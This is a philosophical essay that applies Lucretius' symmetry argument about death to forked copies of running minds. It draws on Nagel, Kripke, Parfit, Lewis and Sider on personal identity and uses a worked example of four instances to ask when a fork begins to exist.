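# Could a forked instance have been created earlier? Lucretius' symmetry argument applied to copies

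## What is the symmetry argument, and what is a forked instance?

The symmetry argument is a case against regarding death as an evil, made by Lucretius, a Roman poet and philosopher of the first century BCE. He argued that nobody minds not having existed before birth, and that nonexistence after death is the same kind of nonexistence, so nobody has reason to mind it either. A forked instance, or fork, is a running mind started from a copy of another running mind's complete state.

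A well-known reply to Lucretius is that a person could have died later but could not have begun earlier. Whatever its merits for human beings, this reply looks less secure for a fork, because somebody chose when the fork started and might have chosen another moment. A short search found no published work that applies Lucretius' argument to forks. The argument, the account of death it attacks and the replies to it come from a literature about human beings, but the application to forks and the definitions and worked example below do not.

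### Lucretius and the Epicureans

Lucretius left one work, *De Rerum Natura* (*On the Nature of Things*), a six-book poem that teaches the philosophy of Epicurus (341–270 BCE). Epicurus held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) reconstructs his argument about death from these premises. Death is not an experience, so it cannot be bad in itself. On this reconstruction, its effects could make it bad only by giving the person painful experiences, and it gives none, because a person and that person's death never overlap in time. Epicureans therefore claim that death is nothing to us. This claim is about being dead, so it allows that a slow and painful process of dying can be as bad as it feels.

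Lucretius adds a comparison with the past in two passages of his third book. In one, he recalls the wars with Carthage, when nobody knew which side would rule the world. People not yet born felt no pain from those wars, and he argues that the dead will feel nothing either, even if earth, sea and sky run together. In the other, he asks the reader to look back at the ages before birth, which he calls, in Martin Ferguson Smith's translation, "a mirror in which nature shows us the time to come after our death". He argues that since the reader finds nothing grim in the time before birth, they should expect nothing grim in the time after death.

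Scholars disagree about how much these lines prove. Warren (2001), in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that our nonexistence was nothing to us before we were born, so it will be nothing to us once we are dead. The second is about how people feel while alive. Nobody is distressed by the thought of the time before their birth, so nobody should be distressed by the thought of the time after their death. Warren thinks Lucretius gave only the first argument, based on the tenses of the Latin verbs. The Carthage passage is about what people felt then and what they will feel later. The mirror passage is less clear, but in it Lucretius wrote that past time "was" nothing to us, although the present tense would have suited a present attitude better.

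If Warren is right, the historical Lucretius added little to Epicurus, who had already said that the dead feel nothing. Modern philosophers mostly discuss something closer to the second argument, with good reason, since someone can be sure that being dead will not hurt and still be appalled that life will end.

### The deprivation account

Such a person is appalled by the loss of more life, and on the deprivation account that loss is itself the harm. Death is bad for someone, on this view, to the extent that it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had. Holding this view means rejecting the Epicurean assumption that a thing can harm people only by bringing them something unpleasant. Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that things can also be bad for us because of what they prevent. A person who lies unconscious through a joyous occasion has lost something, even if no pain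 follows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the account as a comparison of whole lives. Add up everything good and bad in the life as it went, which gives the person's lifetime welfare. Then do the same for the life the person would have had without that death. The harm is the difference:

harm of a death = welfare of the life without that death − welfare of the actual life

The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. The example has no figures, but suppose a good year is worth ten units and a bad year minus ten. Her death then deprives her of 250 − 50 = 200 units. If she would instead have had 25 bad years and five good ones, the total would be −200, and dying at 25 would be good for her. The account therefore allows that some deaths are harmless or even welcome, but it requires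 that some are harmful.

The trouble is that the same subtraction seems to work at the other end of a life. Suppose that Hilda had begun five years earlier, that those years had been good ones, and that she had still died on the same day. Her life would have held 50 more units. By the reasoning that made her early death a harm, her late birth was one too, if a smaller one. Yet hardly anybody mourns a late birth. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, considers this perhaps the hardest challenge that the deprivation account faces. In his layout, slightly reworded, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

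1. Nonexistence before birth is not bad for the person who later comes to exist.
2. Where badness is concerned, nonexistence before birth and nonexistence after death do not differ in any relevant way.
3. Therefore death is not bad for the person who dies.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. This form is about badness, but other writers put the argument in terms of attitudes, as *Selves, Persons, and the Neo-Lucretian Symmetry Problem* (2024) does: since we are indifferent to the one period, we should be indifferent to the other. The two forms are equivalent only if our attitudes ought to match how bad things are. Someone who thinks it reasonable to feel differently about equal losses could accept the first form and resist the second.

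There are three ways out. One is to mind neither period, which means accepting the Epicurean conclusion about death. Another is to mind both. Fred Feldman proposed in 1991 that people should at least try to start regarding late birth as bad, rather than stop regarding early death as bad. That means giving up the first premise, and Cyr, in *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, finds the result harder to believe than the Epicurean conclusion. He grants that some people honestly wish they had been born in time for some historic event, but doubts that anyone feels dread about the centuries they missed.

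Most defenders of the deprivation account reject the second premise by finding a relevant difference between the two periods. Cyr notes that the difference must also plausibly matter to how bad the period is. It is not enough that one period comes before life and the other after, which Lucretius already knew. Nagel and, in an amended form, Frederik Kaufman propose that a person could have died later and remained the same person, whereas anyone who began substantially earlier would have been someone else, or at least someone with a different biography and so not the self we care about. A rival proposal appeals to future bias, the tendency to care more about future goods and evils than about equal past ones.

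### Forks, sources and twins

Lucretius' argument applies only to a subject for whom life can go well or badly, so we assume that a fork has a welfare of its own. A good day of running is good for it, and losing such a day can be a loss to it. The *source* is the instance whose state was copied to make the fork. A *twin* of a fork is any other instance that shares the fork's history up to the copied state, which may be the source, if it is still running, or another fork. *Launch* is when a fork starts to run separately, and *deletion* is when it permanently ends. These terms leave open whether a fork in some sense existed before its launch, which is disputed.

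Forks differ in how old the copied state is. A *live fork* starts immediately from a copy of the source as it runs. A *stored-state fork* starts from a state saved earlier, and whoever launches it decides how long after the save to do so.

Software developers already use a modest form of forking. Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, a guide for programmers who build agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps), distinguishes resuming a session from forking it. A session is the accumulated history of the agent's work: the prompt, the agent's use of its tools, the results and the replies. Resuming a session adds to that history. Forking creates a new session that starts with a copy of the history and then develops separately, while the original stays unchanged and can also be continued. In the guide's example, an agent has analysed a program's login code, and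 the programmer uses the fork to try one method of authentication and the original to continue with another.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a feature that comes closer to a stored-state fork. According to LangChain, a developer can go back to a saved checkpoint and run the program from there. Steps before the checkpoint do not run again, because their results are already saved. Steps after it do run again, and may turn out differently. In that documentation, "replay" means starting from the unchanged checkpoint and "fork" means starting from it after changing the saved state, so a plain stored-state fork corresponds to LangGraph's replay. In another LangGraph manual, LangChain uses the term more loosely and treats any resumption from an earlier checkpoint as a new fork in the history.

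The nearest match to a live fork is in Claude Code, a coding tool. A user in the middle of a conversation can create a fork with the same instructions, tools, model and message history. Anthropic explains that the fork works in the background while the main session continues. The fork returns only its final result. Under the default settings, Claude can also start a fork on its own, so the user doesn't always choose the moment.

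The match is imperfect. These commands copy a conversation but not the surrounding files, so two sessions in one directory can see each other's edits, and the definition's "complete state" might have to include much more than a conversation. Stopping also differs from deletion, which here means that nothing remains from which the instance could continue. Claude can often resume a subagent (a helper session of this kind) after it has finished, because its transcript is kept for 30 days by default. The manuals describe where a program resumes its work, which is no evidence either way on whether it is conscious.

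### Four instances

Suppose an operator starts a mind, A, on day 0 and saves its state on day 100. A keeps running. On day 130 the operator launches two forks, B and C, from the saved state. The same day, the operator also copies A while it is running and immediately launches the copy as D. On day 140 the operator deletes B and D, while A and C keep running.

| Instance | Where its state comes from | Starts to run separately | Days of history at that point | After day 140 |
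|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a fresh start | day 0 | 0 | runs on |
| B | A's state, saved on day 100 | day 130 | 100 | deleted |
| C | A's state, saved on day 100 | day 130 | 100 | runs on |
| D | A's state, copied on day 130 | day 130 | 130 | deleted |

B and D each run separately for ten days, but they start with different memories. B's memories stop at day 100 and resume at day 130, while D's have no gap. A, C and D are all twins of B because each has B's first hundred days in its own history. D's only twin is A, because B and C have no memory of the thirty days after the save.

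The deprivation account applies fairly easily to the deletions. If B would have had good days after day 140, deletion deprived it of those days. B's case also allows a comparison that Hilda's does not. C started from the same state on the same day and is still running, so an observer can get some idea of what B missed, although C may have better or worse luck than B would have had. The saved file from day 100 may still exist, but that does not help B, because a new launch from it would produce an instance with no memory of B's ten days.

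The launches make this case a test of the claim that nobody could have begun substantially earlier. B's operator had a finished set of memories in storage from day 100 and chose to launch B with them on day 130, though the same file was available on day 101. Nobody makes such a choice in an ordinary human birth. So if B began too late to enjoy days it might have had, the cause was the operator's decision, which could easily have been different.

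The appeal to biography is weaker for forked instances because they share a past. A human being who began life decades earlier would have grown up among other people and formed different memories. An instance launched from the file on day 101 would have remembered exactly what B remembered on day 130, and so would any number of others. A past that A and C also remember can hardly be what makes B the particular individual it is.

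D is in the example because it has one of these features without the other. The operator chose its launch date too, and it shares its whole past with A. But a copy made on day 101 could not have had D's memories, because A had not yet lived through the thirty days that D remembers.

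## Why did Nagel hold that nobody could have been born earlier?

In "Death", Nagel gave the essential-origin reply to Lucretius. He argued that anyone born much earlier would have been someone else, so a late birth, unlike an early death, deprives nobody of anything.

### The argument in "Death"

The reply rests on a view about misfortune that Nagel develops earlier in the essay. He thinks that what is good or bad for someone often depends less on their condition at a given moment than on their history and what they could have become. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant, fed, dry and untroubled by his condition. The patient was in much the same state at three months old, when nobody pitied him. We pity him now because of who he was and who he could have been.

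Death is a loss of possibilities in the same way, but Nagel insists that a loss must belong to somebody. Beethoven may have regretted having no children. It was no misfortune for the children he never had, since there are no such people to suffer it. The argument about birth and death then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person loses a stretch of time only if they would have been alive in it had things gone differently.
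2. Anyone who dies would have lived on, at least for a while, had they not died then.
3. So death costs its victim some life.
4. Anyone born substantially earlier than a given person would have been someone else.
5. So that person would not have been alive long before their actual birth, however things had gone.
6. So being born when they were cost them no life.

Hilda, who died at 25, illustrates Nagel's argument. If she had lived longer, the extra years would have been hers. But if her parents had had a daughter thirty years earlier, that girl would have been someone else, so Hilda did not miss those thirty years. Nagel allows that a person could have been born slightly earlier, as a premature baby, but writes that "anyone born substantially earlier than he was would have been someone else".

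The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, which Nagel supports with a principle about possible lives. "Distinct possible lives of a single person can diverge from a common beginning," he writes, but they cannot start differently and converge on the same ending. Hilda might have become a doctor or gone to sea, and both are ways her life could have gone because both start with the same infant. According to Nagel, a life that started thirty years before hers in another town and happened to end exactly as hers did would belong to a second possible person, not to Hilda.

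That seems right about the example, but the example changes nearly everything about the start of the life, and the principle doesn't specify what makes two beginnings the same. If the date is part of a beginning, then the principle already contains the fourth step and can't be used to support it. If a beginning depends only on which infant starts to live, or on which cells the infant grows from, then an earlier life could share Hilda's beginning as long as the same cells had started to grow sooner. Nagel discusses freezing in the same essay, and remarks that a person frozen for three hundred years might experience nothing worse than an abrupt break. But he is considering people frozen partway through their lives, and doesn't ask what would follow from freezing someone at the start.

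### Kripke's principle and the date

Nagel offers no theory of which features of an origin are essential. Yi (2021) notes in *Lucretian Symmetry and the Content-Based Approach* that philosophers often associate Nagel's claim with one Saul Kripke made in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke held that a material object that originated in a certain hunk of matter "could not have had its origin in any other matter".

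His best-known example is a wooden table. It could not originally have been made of ice or from a different block of wood. Someone might have built a table just like it from another block, but that would have been a different table. The principle applies only to origins, so the table could still turn into ice later. For human beings, the original material is a particular egg and sperm, and a child who grew from other cells would have been a different child, however similar.

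*My Beginnings* (Belshaw, 2007) describes a potter whose assistant picks a ball of clay from a bin more or less at random. If Kripke's principle is right, the assistant's choice determines which vase comes to exist, even if nobody could tell the results apart. Belshaw expects many people to find that hard to believe. Kripke also sketched a supporting proof, which matters more for copies than for babies. Even if the principle is true, however, it contains no mention of time.

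Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody could in fact have been conceived at a much different time. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would not have been you. This conclusion needs both Kripke's premise about which cells are essential to a person and a separate premise about when those cells were available. The second premise is a fact about how human bodies usually work.

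Belshaw replies that technology can change this. Clinics can delay conception by freezing eggs and sperm, and can delay an embryo's development by freezing the embryo. He suggests that some people born in 2150 may well have been born in 2050 if nobody had frozen the material they came from. Those people would seem to have begun a century later than they could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about someone who grew from a zygote (a fertilised egg) frozen for a very long time. If the zygote had been frozen only briefly, the same person could seemingly have begun far earlier.

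If your parents conceived you in the ordinary way, the freezing cases show only that you could have begun later. Critics need other examples to show that you could have begun earlier, and Yi collects several. In 2006, Jeff McMahan imagined that his mother's ovaries had released the same egg sooner and that a sperm with copies of the same chromosomes had fertilised it. A strict follower of Kripke can reject this example because it involves a different sperm, though McMahan rejects so strict a view. Stephen Rosenbaum had pointed out in 1989, without needing a substitute sperm, that an earlier start is logically impossible only if it is logically impossible for that particular sperm and egg to have existed and fused earlier. He saw no such impossibility. Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer drew the general conclusion in 1993 that someone can hold that a person's gametes are essential to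 them without holding that the date they began is.

The meaning of "born" also matters in these arguments. In *Fischer and Lamenting Nonexistence*, Harman (2011) observes that we do not come into existence at birth, and she thinks we do so at conception. If she is right, someone who spent a century as a frozen embryo existed for that whole century, and an earlier thaw would have given them an earlier childhood but not an earlier beginning. Frozen gametes avoid this complication, because nobody exists until the egg and sperm meet. The embryo case is troubling for the deprivation account whether or not the person existed while frozen. A century in a freezer contains no good days, so if the same person could have been thawed at once, the delay may have deprived them of some.

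The critics' argument also has a gap. Kripke's principle implies that a person could not have come from other cells, but it does not follow that anyone who came from the same cells would have been that person. Parfit accepted something close to this second claim, with an exception for twins, but Belshaw doubts it, since one ball of clay could make many different vases. Lee (2022) argues against it using evidence from embryology. Some cells in an early embryo give rise to the infant, while others produce only part of the placenta. Lee argues that the cells could have taken different roles, so a different single child could have come from the same zygote.

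A defender of Nagel can use this gap to grant that a clinic might have thawed the embryo decades sooner and still deny that the resulting child would have been the same person. They can't appeal to Kripke for the denial, though, because the matter is the same in both histories. They would have to argue that the date, or something that changes with it, makes the difference.

### Nozick's spores

When "Death" appeared in his collection *Mortal Questions* (1979), Nagel added a footnote to the 1970 text, admitting that the argument strikes him as "too sophisticated" to explain such a simple difference in attitude. He doesn't elaborate, but one reason to share his doubt is that many people dread death and never think about the time before their birth, yet few of them have a view about the conditions under which they would have been someone else.

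Nagel's footnote then describes a case that Robert Nozick suggested to him. Suppose we discovered that each person develops from an individual spore that existed indefinitely long before the person's birth. In nature, a spore never hatches more than a hundred years before it permanently ceases to exist. Then somebody finds a way to make spores hatch early, and people are born with thousands of years of active life ahead of them. A person who hatched naturally could imagine having come into existence thousands of years earlier.

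The hundred-year limit in Nozick's story keeps the spore's end roughly where it was, so hatching early lengthens a life. Merely moving a normal lifespan back in time would benefit nobody. Nagel sets aside whether the early hatchling would really be the same person, even given the same spore. If it would, then being born at a certain time can deprive someone of many earlier years of life, which his argument was meant to rule out.

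Nagel thinks that people in this situation would have cause for regret, but that it would feel different from what many people feel about death. He takes this as a sign that the deprivation account leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness, and he concedes that, if so, Lucretius' argument is still unanswered. He suspects that an answer would need a general account of the difference between our attitudes to the past and the future of our own lives, which also appears in our attitudes to past and future pain. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he moved further in this direction and called the difference "a fact perhaps too deep for explanation". By then he was relying on future bias instead of a claim about when a person could have been born.

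Nagel may concede more than the case requires. He infers from a difference in feeling that there is a gap in the account of why death is bad. But two losses can be equally bad and still call for different feelings. The spores would then be a problem for an account of our attitudes, not for the deprivation account of harm. The spore case challenges the fourth step more directly, because it gives what looks like the same individual an earlier start. Nagel's only reply is to leave the question of identity open.

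### A narrower defence

Johansson (2002), in *Nagels argument för asymmetri*, looks for a context in which Nagel's original argument is less open to objection. He acknowledges that most commentators reject the argument and that Nagel himself later seems to reject it too. But he suggests that the usual objections are awkward for an opponent who follows Lucretius in denying that death is bad.

Before defending the claim, Johansson clarifies that he takes it to be about what is essential to a person, whatever name or description we use for them. It is contradictory to say that Hilda was born earlier than she was actually born, but it is equally contradictory to say that she died later than she actually died, so a purely logical reading of the claim would not distinguish birth from death. He also weakens the claim to say only that Hilda could not have been born earlier, which is all Nagel's argument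 needs. Perhaps she could have been born later, since freezing might have delayed her conception.

That leaves people who did come from frozen gametes, which somebody could have thawed sooner. Johansson exempts them from the claim and admits that the exemption may be a problem for Nagel. The problem is serious, because if these people could have begun earlier since their gametes already existed, then the obstacle for everyone else seems to be that suitable gametes didn't exist at the earlier date. That is an accident of circumstance, and it is hard to see why it should be part of what makes a person who they are.

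Johansson considers the objection that it doesn't matter whether we could have been born earlier. Parfit had remarked that the Pythagoreans reasonably regretted that the square root of two is irrational, although it could not have been rational. Perhaps, then, we could reasonably regret not having begun to exist earlier, even if that was impossible. Johansson answers that the Pythagoreans' regret may make sense only because, before the proof, the result might have been different for all anyone knew. In any case, Nagel's point is about deprivation, and it would be odd to say that someone was deprived of money they could not possibly have had.

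Johansson responds to the spore example by distinguishing what we might discover from what could have been the case. We can imagine finding out that we grew from spores, since we can't be certain that we didn't. It doesn't follow that people who in fact grew from ordinary cells could have grown from spores. Similarly, in an example he borrows from Kripke, cats might turn out to be demons for all we know, but if cats are in fact mammals, then no demon could have been a cat. Johansson doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and is unsure whether someone who grew from a spore could have been one of us.

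He then argues that the answer makes little difference to a follower of Lucretius. Suppose that we could have hatched earlier, so our late births deprived us of good years. If that loss is bad, the Lucretian premise that nonexistence before birth is not bad for anyone is false, and losing later years through death is presumably bad too. Johansson makes the same reply to an objection about time travel. If a traveller could live in the centuries before their birth, they could also visit the centuries after their death. Dying would still deprive them of some years that they could have had without a time machine, so birth and death would still differ.

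This works against someone who asserts that late birth deprives us of life and yet is harmless. A Lucretian doesn't have to assert both, and can argue by reduction to absurdity instead. Ishihara (石原, 2023) sets out the problem in this form in *死と誕生前の非存在は何が違うのか* ("How do death and prenatal nonexistence differ?"). If the deprivation account were true, it would be fitting to regret late birth as well as death. But ordinarily it is fitting to regret only death, so the account is false. The spores help a Lucretian who argues this way, because they are a case in which the account makes late birth a great loss.

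Johansson considers a critic who rejects the deprivation account outright because nothing can be bad for people at a time when they are not alive. He replies that such a critic could attack the badness of death directly, without bringing in birth. That is true of this critic, but the reduction to absurdity does need the comparison with birth, which is supposed to discredit the account. So even when the critics are followers of Lucretius, the defence works against only one of the two arguments open to them.

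### What could tie a person to a date

The fourth step therefore needs a premise that Kripke's principle does not provide. The most direct premise would be that the date itself is essential, so nobody could have begun in any other year, even if everything else had stayed the same. Brueckner and Fischer call this a highly contentious metaphysical claim, and a case of Belshaw's makes it look implausible. Suppose someone is born today into a closed, controlled environment that would be easy to reproduce. If a clinic had frozen the embryo instead, and somebody had rebuilt the environment two hundred years later and let the child grow up there, the child would have had the same body and mind. Belshaw concludes that it would have been the same person, and it is hard to see how the date alone could make the child someone else.

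Yet Belshaw agrees with Nagel about nearly every real case, because a different date normally brings different surroundings, which he thinks do much to form a mind. He imagines that his parents had given him away at one day old to a family in Japan, where the child grew up speaking Japanese and wrestling sumo. He thinks he would then never have existed, although the body would have been the same. He says the same of a newborn frozen for two hundred years and then brought up among strangers. He therefore reaches Nagel's conclusion on psychological grounds, and accepts that it fails wherever someone could change the date and keep the surroundings. Kaufman answers the frozen embryo case similarly, saying that the human organism could have started sooner but the person could not.

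Others think the person would be the same in such cases. McMahan, whom Ishihara quotes, thinks he himself might have led a life that began 15 years earlier. He has good reason not to want that life, because he would never have married his wife or had his children. That may explain why he doesn't mind having started late, but Nagel's explanation was that he could not have started sooner.

Defenders of the essential-origin reply therefore have to name something that a person could not have lacked, but would have lacked if they had begun earlier. The material a person came from doesn't meet this test if it was already available earlier, as a frozen embryo is. A person's biography seems more promising, but it ties them to a date only to the extent that its events had not yet happened when the person began.

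## When does a forked instance begin to exist?

Whether B could have begun earlier depends on when it began. The candidates are day 0, from which B remembers events; day 100, when the operator saved the state B started from; and day 130, when B started running. If B began on day 130, the question is whether the operator could have created B itself by launching the file sooner. If B began on day 0, it began when A did, and the question is whether A could have started before day 0, which is unrelated to any launch decision. For D, the only candidates are day 0 and day 130, because the operator copied and launched it on the same day.

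The main answers come from philosophers writing about humans who divide. In the usual example, surgeons transplant the two halves of one person's brain into different bodies, and two people wake up with the original's memories and character. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, explains why this is a puzzle. Either of the two would have been the original if the other had never existed, and it is hard to believe that another person's existence could prevent that. But they are two different people, so they cannot both be the original. Forks raise the same puzzle, since on day 135 four instances remember day 50. Except in one example by David Lewis, these philosophers did not discuss stored copies, so the conclusions about B and D below extend their theories.

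### A new individual at launch

On the new-individual view, a fork first exists at its launch. B and D are both new on day 130, and whatever they seem to remember from before then happened to someone else. One way to reach this view is to combine a psychological theory of identity with a ban on branching. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, sums up such a theory in a formula:

personal identity = R + U

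R stands for psychological continuity or connectedness, made up of links such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the act that carries it out. U stands for uniqueness: only one future person has relation R to the present one. Parfit accepts any cause of R, so a saved file can cause it, as a brain does. The mind running on day 50 therefore has relation R to B, but it also has R to A, C and D, so uniqueness fails and B is not the individual who was there on day 50.

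Strictly applied, the formula implies that A is not that individual either, so the launches ended A without interrupting it. A closest-continuer theory can avoid this result. It holds that the later candidate most continuous with the original is the original, and that if candidates tie, the original has ceased to exist. Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, illustrates the theory with the ship of Theseus. The owners replace the ship's planks one by one while a hoarder collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The continuously repaired ship is the closer continuer, so it is the original, and the hoarder's ship is new.

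A would be like the repaired ship and would keep its beginning on day 0, but only if the theory gives a lot of weight to uninterrupted running. On day 130, B is exactly like A was on day 100, while A has had thirty days to change. D is exactly like A on day 130. By resemblance alone, B would be a closer continuer than A of the mind that the operator saved, and D would tie with A.

Stored states also cause a problem for strict bans on branching that ordinary division does not. If we set D aside and count only rivals that exist at the same time, A has no rival on day 115, so it is the individual who was there on day 50. On day 131 B is a rival, so A is not that individual. Yet A on day 131 is the same individual as A on day 115, because B does not continue A's life from day 115 and so is not a rival over that interval. These claims are inconsistent. A stricter ban, which Baber quotes from Dean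 Zimmerman, rules out branching anywhere along the chain between the earlier and the later person. That removes the inconsistency, but it makes A's survival from day 50 to day 115 depend on whether the operator launches a file on day 130.

The usual objection to these theories is that they make identity depend on outsiders. Suppose the operator had deleted A on day 100 and launched only B on day 130. B would have had no rival, so it would have been A, resumed after a pause, and would have begun on day 0. If the operator had launched C as well, B would have begun on day 130. B's memory and processing could be the same in both cases. Williams (2011), in *Part-Intrinsicality*, observes that survival seems to depend on what goes on with the person, not on the surroundings. Baber accepts that convention can decide which ship is which, perhaps for an insurance claim, but not whether a person survives.

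Parfit accepts that identity depends on outsiders but denies that this is important. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone could have known everything that happened without deciding whether the old party had ceased to exist or had continued as one of the new ones. He thinks that whether the original person survives division is likewise an empty question, although the best description is that neither successor is the original. Someone about to divide should be concerned with relation R rather than identity. Relation R holds in full to each successor, and a second successor elsewhere cannot change the nature of the relation to the first. Parfit thinks that regarding division as death confuses having two successors with having none.

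Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, finds Parfit's view of survival counterintuitive, because concern for another person seems unlike the everyday concern people have for themselves. But if Parfit is right, his reasoning seems to apply to beginnings too. If B had been launched alone after A's deletion, it would have had a hundred days of its own past. Launching C beside it does not weaken B's connection with those days. So on Parfit's view, the best description is that B began on day 130, but that date matters little.

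The new-individual view can also rest on a physical requirement that doesn't involve rivals. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that an object persists only if its earlier states do enough to cause its later ones. If one of Michelangelo's statues had crumbled away and somebody put the same matter back into the same shape, the result would be a replica. Weber is writing about the transfer of a human mind to artificial hardware, and he thinks a person might survive the gradual replacement of neurons by silicon chips, but not a procedure that scans the brain and builds a copy. Forking resembles the second procedure, except that it leaves the original running. On this theory, A still began on day 0, and B and D began on day 130, whatever else is running.

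Weber is answering Wiley and Koene, who argued in 2016 that the speed of replacement cannot matter. They imagined a series of cases, from replacing a thousand neurons per second, which would take about a thousand days, to replacing all the neurons at once. They saw no plausible point at which the person would stop surviving. Weber replies that speed matters only as a sign of how much of the required causation remains within the object, and that sudden replacement leaves little or none.

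Software makes this requirement harder to apply. If the operator paused A overnight and restarted it from a file on another machine, the new process would relate to the old one much as B relates to A. A defender of the theory has to say either that moving A would end it, or that A can survive a pause as a stored file even though B, started from such a file, is not a continuation of A. The pause alone may not end A, since Zimmerman, as Baber reports, allows that objects can skip a period of time if the right causal links cross the gap.

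### A shared past

On Lewis' theory, every successor shares the original's past. He held that a person is a series of short-lived parts, or stages, linked by psychological continuity. Two people can share stages, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Lewis (1983) therefore holds in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that when a person divides, there were two people all along. Applied to forks, this is the multiple-occupancy view, on which A, B, C and D all began on day 0. D separated from A on day 130, but its life did not start at its launch.

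B seems to have separated from A before its launch, judging by an example that Lewis takes from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. Technicians record your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats this as a division that happens at the time of the recording, and he says that the person who wakes in the new body is "interrupted in time". B's history is much the same, except that A did not die. So B separated from A on day 100, when the operator saved the file, and the launch on day 130 resumed a life that had already lasted a hundred days before a thirty-day gap.

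Critics object that this view counts too many people. It implies that four individuals were present on day 50, when only one mind was running, with one train of thought. If the operator launches fifty more forks from the same file next year, then there were already fifty-four on day 50. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objects that Lewis counts what looks like one ordinary person as two "only because of what will happen later". He compares this with claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. Sider asks why, if there are two people in the room and each weighs 150 pounds, they would not weigh 300 pounds together.

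Sider acknowledges that the question about weight is easy to answer, because the two people overlap completely at that time. To answer the question about number, Lewis proposes counting people as one for as long as they share their stages. Similarly, where two roads share a stretch, someone who has to cross it wants to be told that there is one road to cross. By this count, there was one individual on day 50 and there are four on day 135. Sider replies that this is not really counting, because the pedestrian wants to know the number of road segments. If a single winding road crossed the path three times, the helpful answer would be three.

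The complaint about later events seems weaker than the complaint about numbers. The launches on day 130 don't change anything that happened on day 50. They only make another description of what happened then true, just as a junction miles away can make it true that this stretch of road belongs to two roads.

But another of Lewis' defences does not apply to forks. In a passage Sider quotes, Lewis says that people never really divide outside science fiction and philosophy, so it may not be so bad to describe division in a peculiar way. He did not extend this excuse to merely possible divisions, because those are everywhere. If operators copied minds routinely, actual divisions would be everywhere too. Sider thinks frequency never mattered, since a method of counting either works or doesn't.

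Sharing stages also limits what each individual can want. According to Lewis' theory, nobody on day 90 could have wished for B's survival in particular, because every thought B had belonged equally to A, C and D. They could have wished for all of them to survive, or for at least one to survive. Lewis argues that the ordinary desire to survive is mainly a desire for at least one survivor. A and C did survive, so B's deletion may not have frustrated the desire to survive that B had before the separation. Sider replies that something can matter to people who cannot form a desire about it. If a patient in a coma is going to recover and face torture, that is already bad for the patient. So deletion can deprive B of good days even though nobody on day 90 could have wished for them on B's behalf.

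### Thirty days in storage

If B already had a life when the operator saved the file, its time in storage interrupted that life. In "Death", Nagel observes that most people would not regard a long spell in a freezer as a misfortune in itself, and he takes this as a sign that they do not object to death merely because it involves a long period of nonexistence. He thinks it would be inappropriate to pity people who were "temporarily out of circulation", provided that freezing did not shorten their conscious lives. By this standard, the gap harmed B only if it reduced B's running time, which depends on when B would otherwise have been running.

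Whether B existed during the gap is less clear. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on death considers a device that takes a person apart, stores the atoms and later reassembles them. According to the article, many of us would expect to survive this, but we clearly would not exist while our atoms were in storage. A later edition claims only that we would not be *living* in the interval. An idle file is similar to the stored atoms. It contains what somebody would need to resume B's life, but nobody is living that life. If B did not exist in storage, it has a period of nonexistence between its beginning and its end.

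### One person at a time

Sider's stage theory, which Katherine Hawley also defends, lets the instances share a past without implying that several people existed before the fork. Sider agrees with Lewis that there are stages, but he identifies a person with a single momentary stage instead of the whole series. There was one stage on day 50, so there was one person. A momentary person can still have a past, he says, because "Ted was once a boy" is true if an earlier stage was a boy and is linked to the present Ted in the way that ordinary survival requires. The stage on day 50 is linked to all four instances, so each can truly say "I existed on day 50". Someone speaking on day 50 could also have truly said "I will be B" and "I will be C", but not "I will be both B and C", because no later stage is both.

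Stage theory follows Lewis's model of possibility. On that model, Hubert Humphrey might have won an election because someone sufficiently like him, his counterpart, wins in another possible world. Kripke objected that Humphrey would not care about somebody else's victory, and John Perry similarly complained that stage theory seems to replace a person's own past and future with other people's. Sider replies that the earlier stage only explains how the present person comes to have a past, so B itself has the property of having existed on day 50.

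He admits that his view has drawbacks. Strictly speaking, no person exists at more than one time. He also concedes that when people count across all of time, they must be counting series of stages rather than single stages. Asking how many individuals the operator has ever run would therefore bring back the overlapping individuals of Lewis' theory.

Stage theory can also explain why B seems to be both new and more than a hundred days old. Sider considers a coin that somebody melts on Tuesday. On Monday the coin and the lump of copper were the same thing, but after the melting the lump still exists and the coin doesn't. He explains this by saying that "will exist" refers to one kind of continuity when we talk about coins and another when we talk about lumps. Similarly, someone who asks how long B has existed may be thinking of psychological continuity, which goes back to day 0, or of a continuous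 process on a machine, which goes back only to day 130.

In his later paper, Sider argues that the link between a person's past and future selves may hold in only one direction. He imagines a man who fights crime every night. At night the man remembers his daytime life and can truly say that he lived it. By day he can't remember or anticipate the nights, so Sider thinks it would be false for him to say that he will fight crime that evening. A source that operators often copy is in a somewhat similar position, since it never remembers what its forks do, while they all remember its life. So perhaps B existed on day 50, even though nobody could truly have said then, "I will be B".

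The comparison is doubtful, however, because a source can plan for its forks. Parfit points out that someone about to divide could decide that one successor will roam the world while the other stays at home, and both would inherit the decision.

### Counting artificial subjects

Writers on the moral status of AI also have to decide how to count copies. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) assumes, without arguing for it, that "each running instance is a separate subject", though it allows that instances which share information might form a larger whole. This position gives four subjects on day 135, and Lewis and Sider would also count four on that day. Their accounts disagree about how many of the four were already present on day 50, and counting running instances does not address that question.

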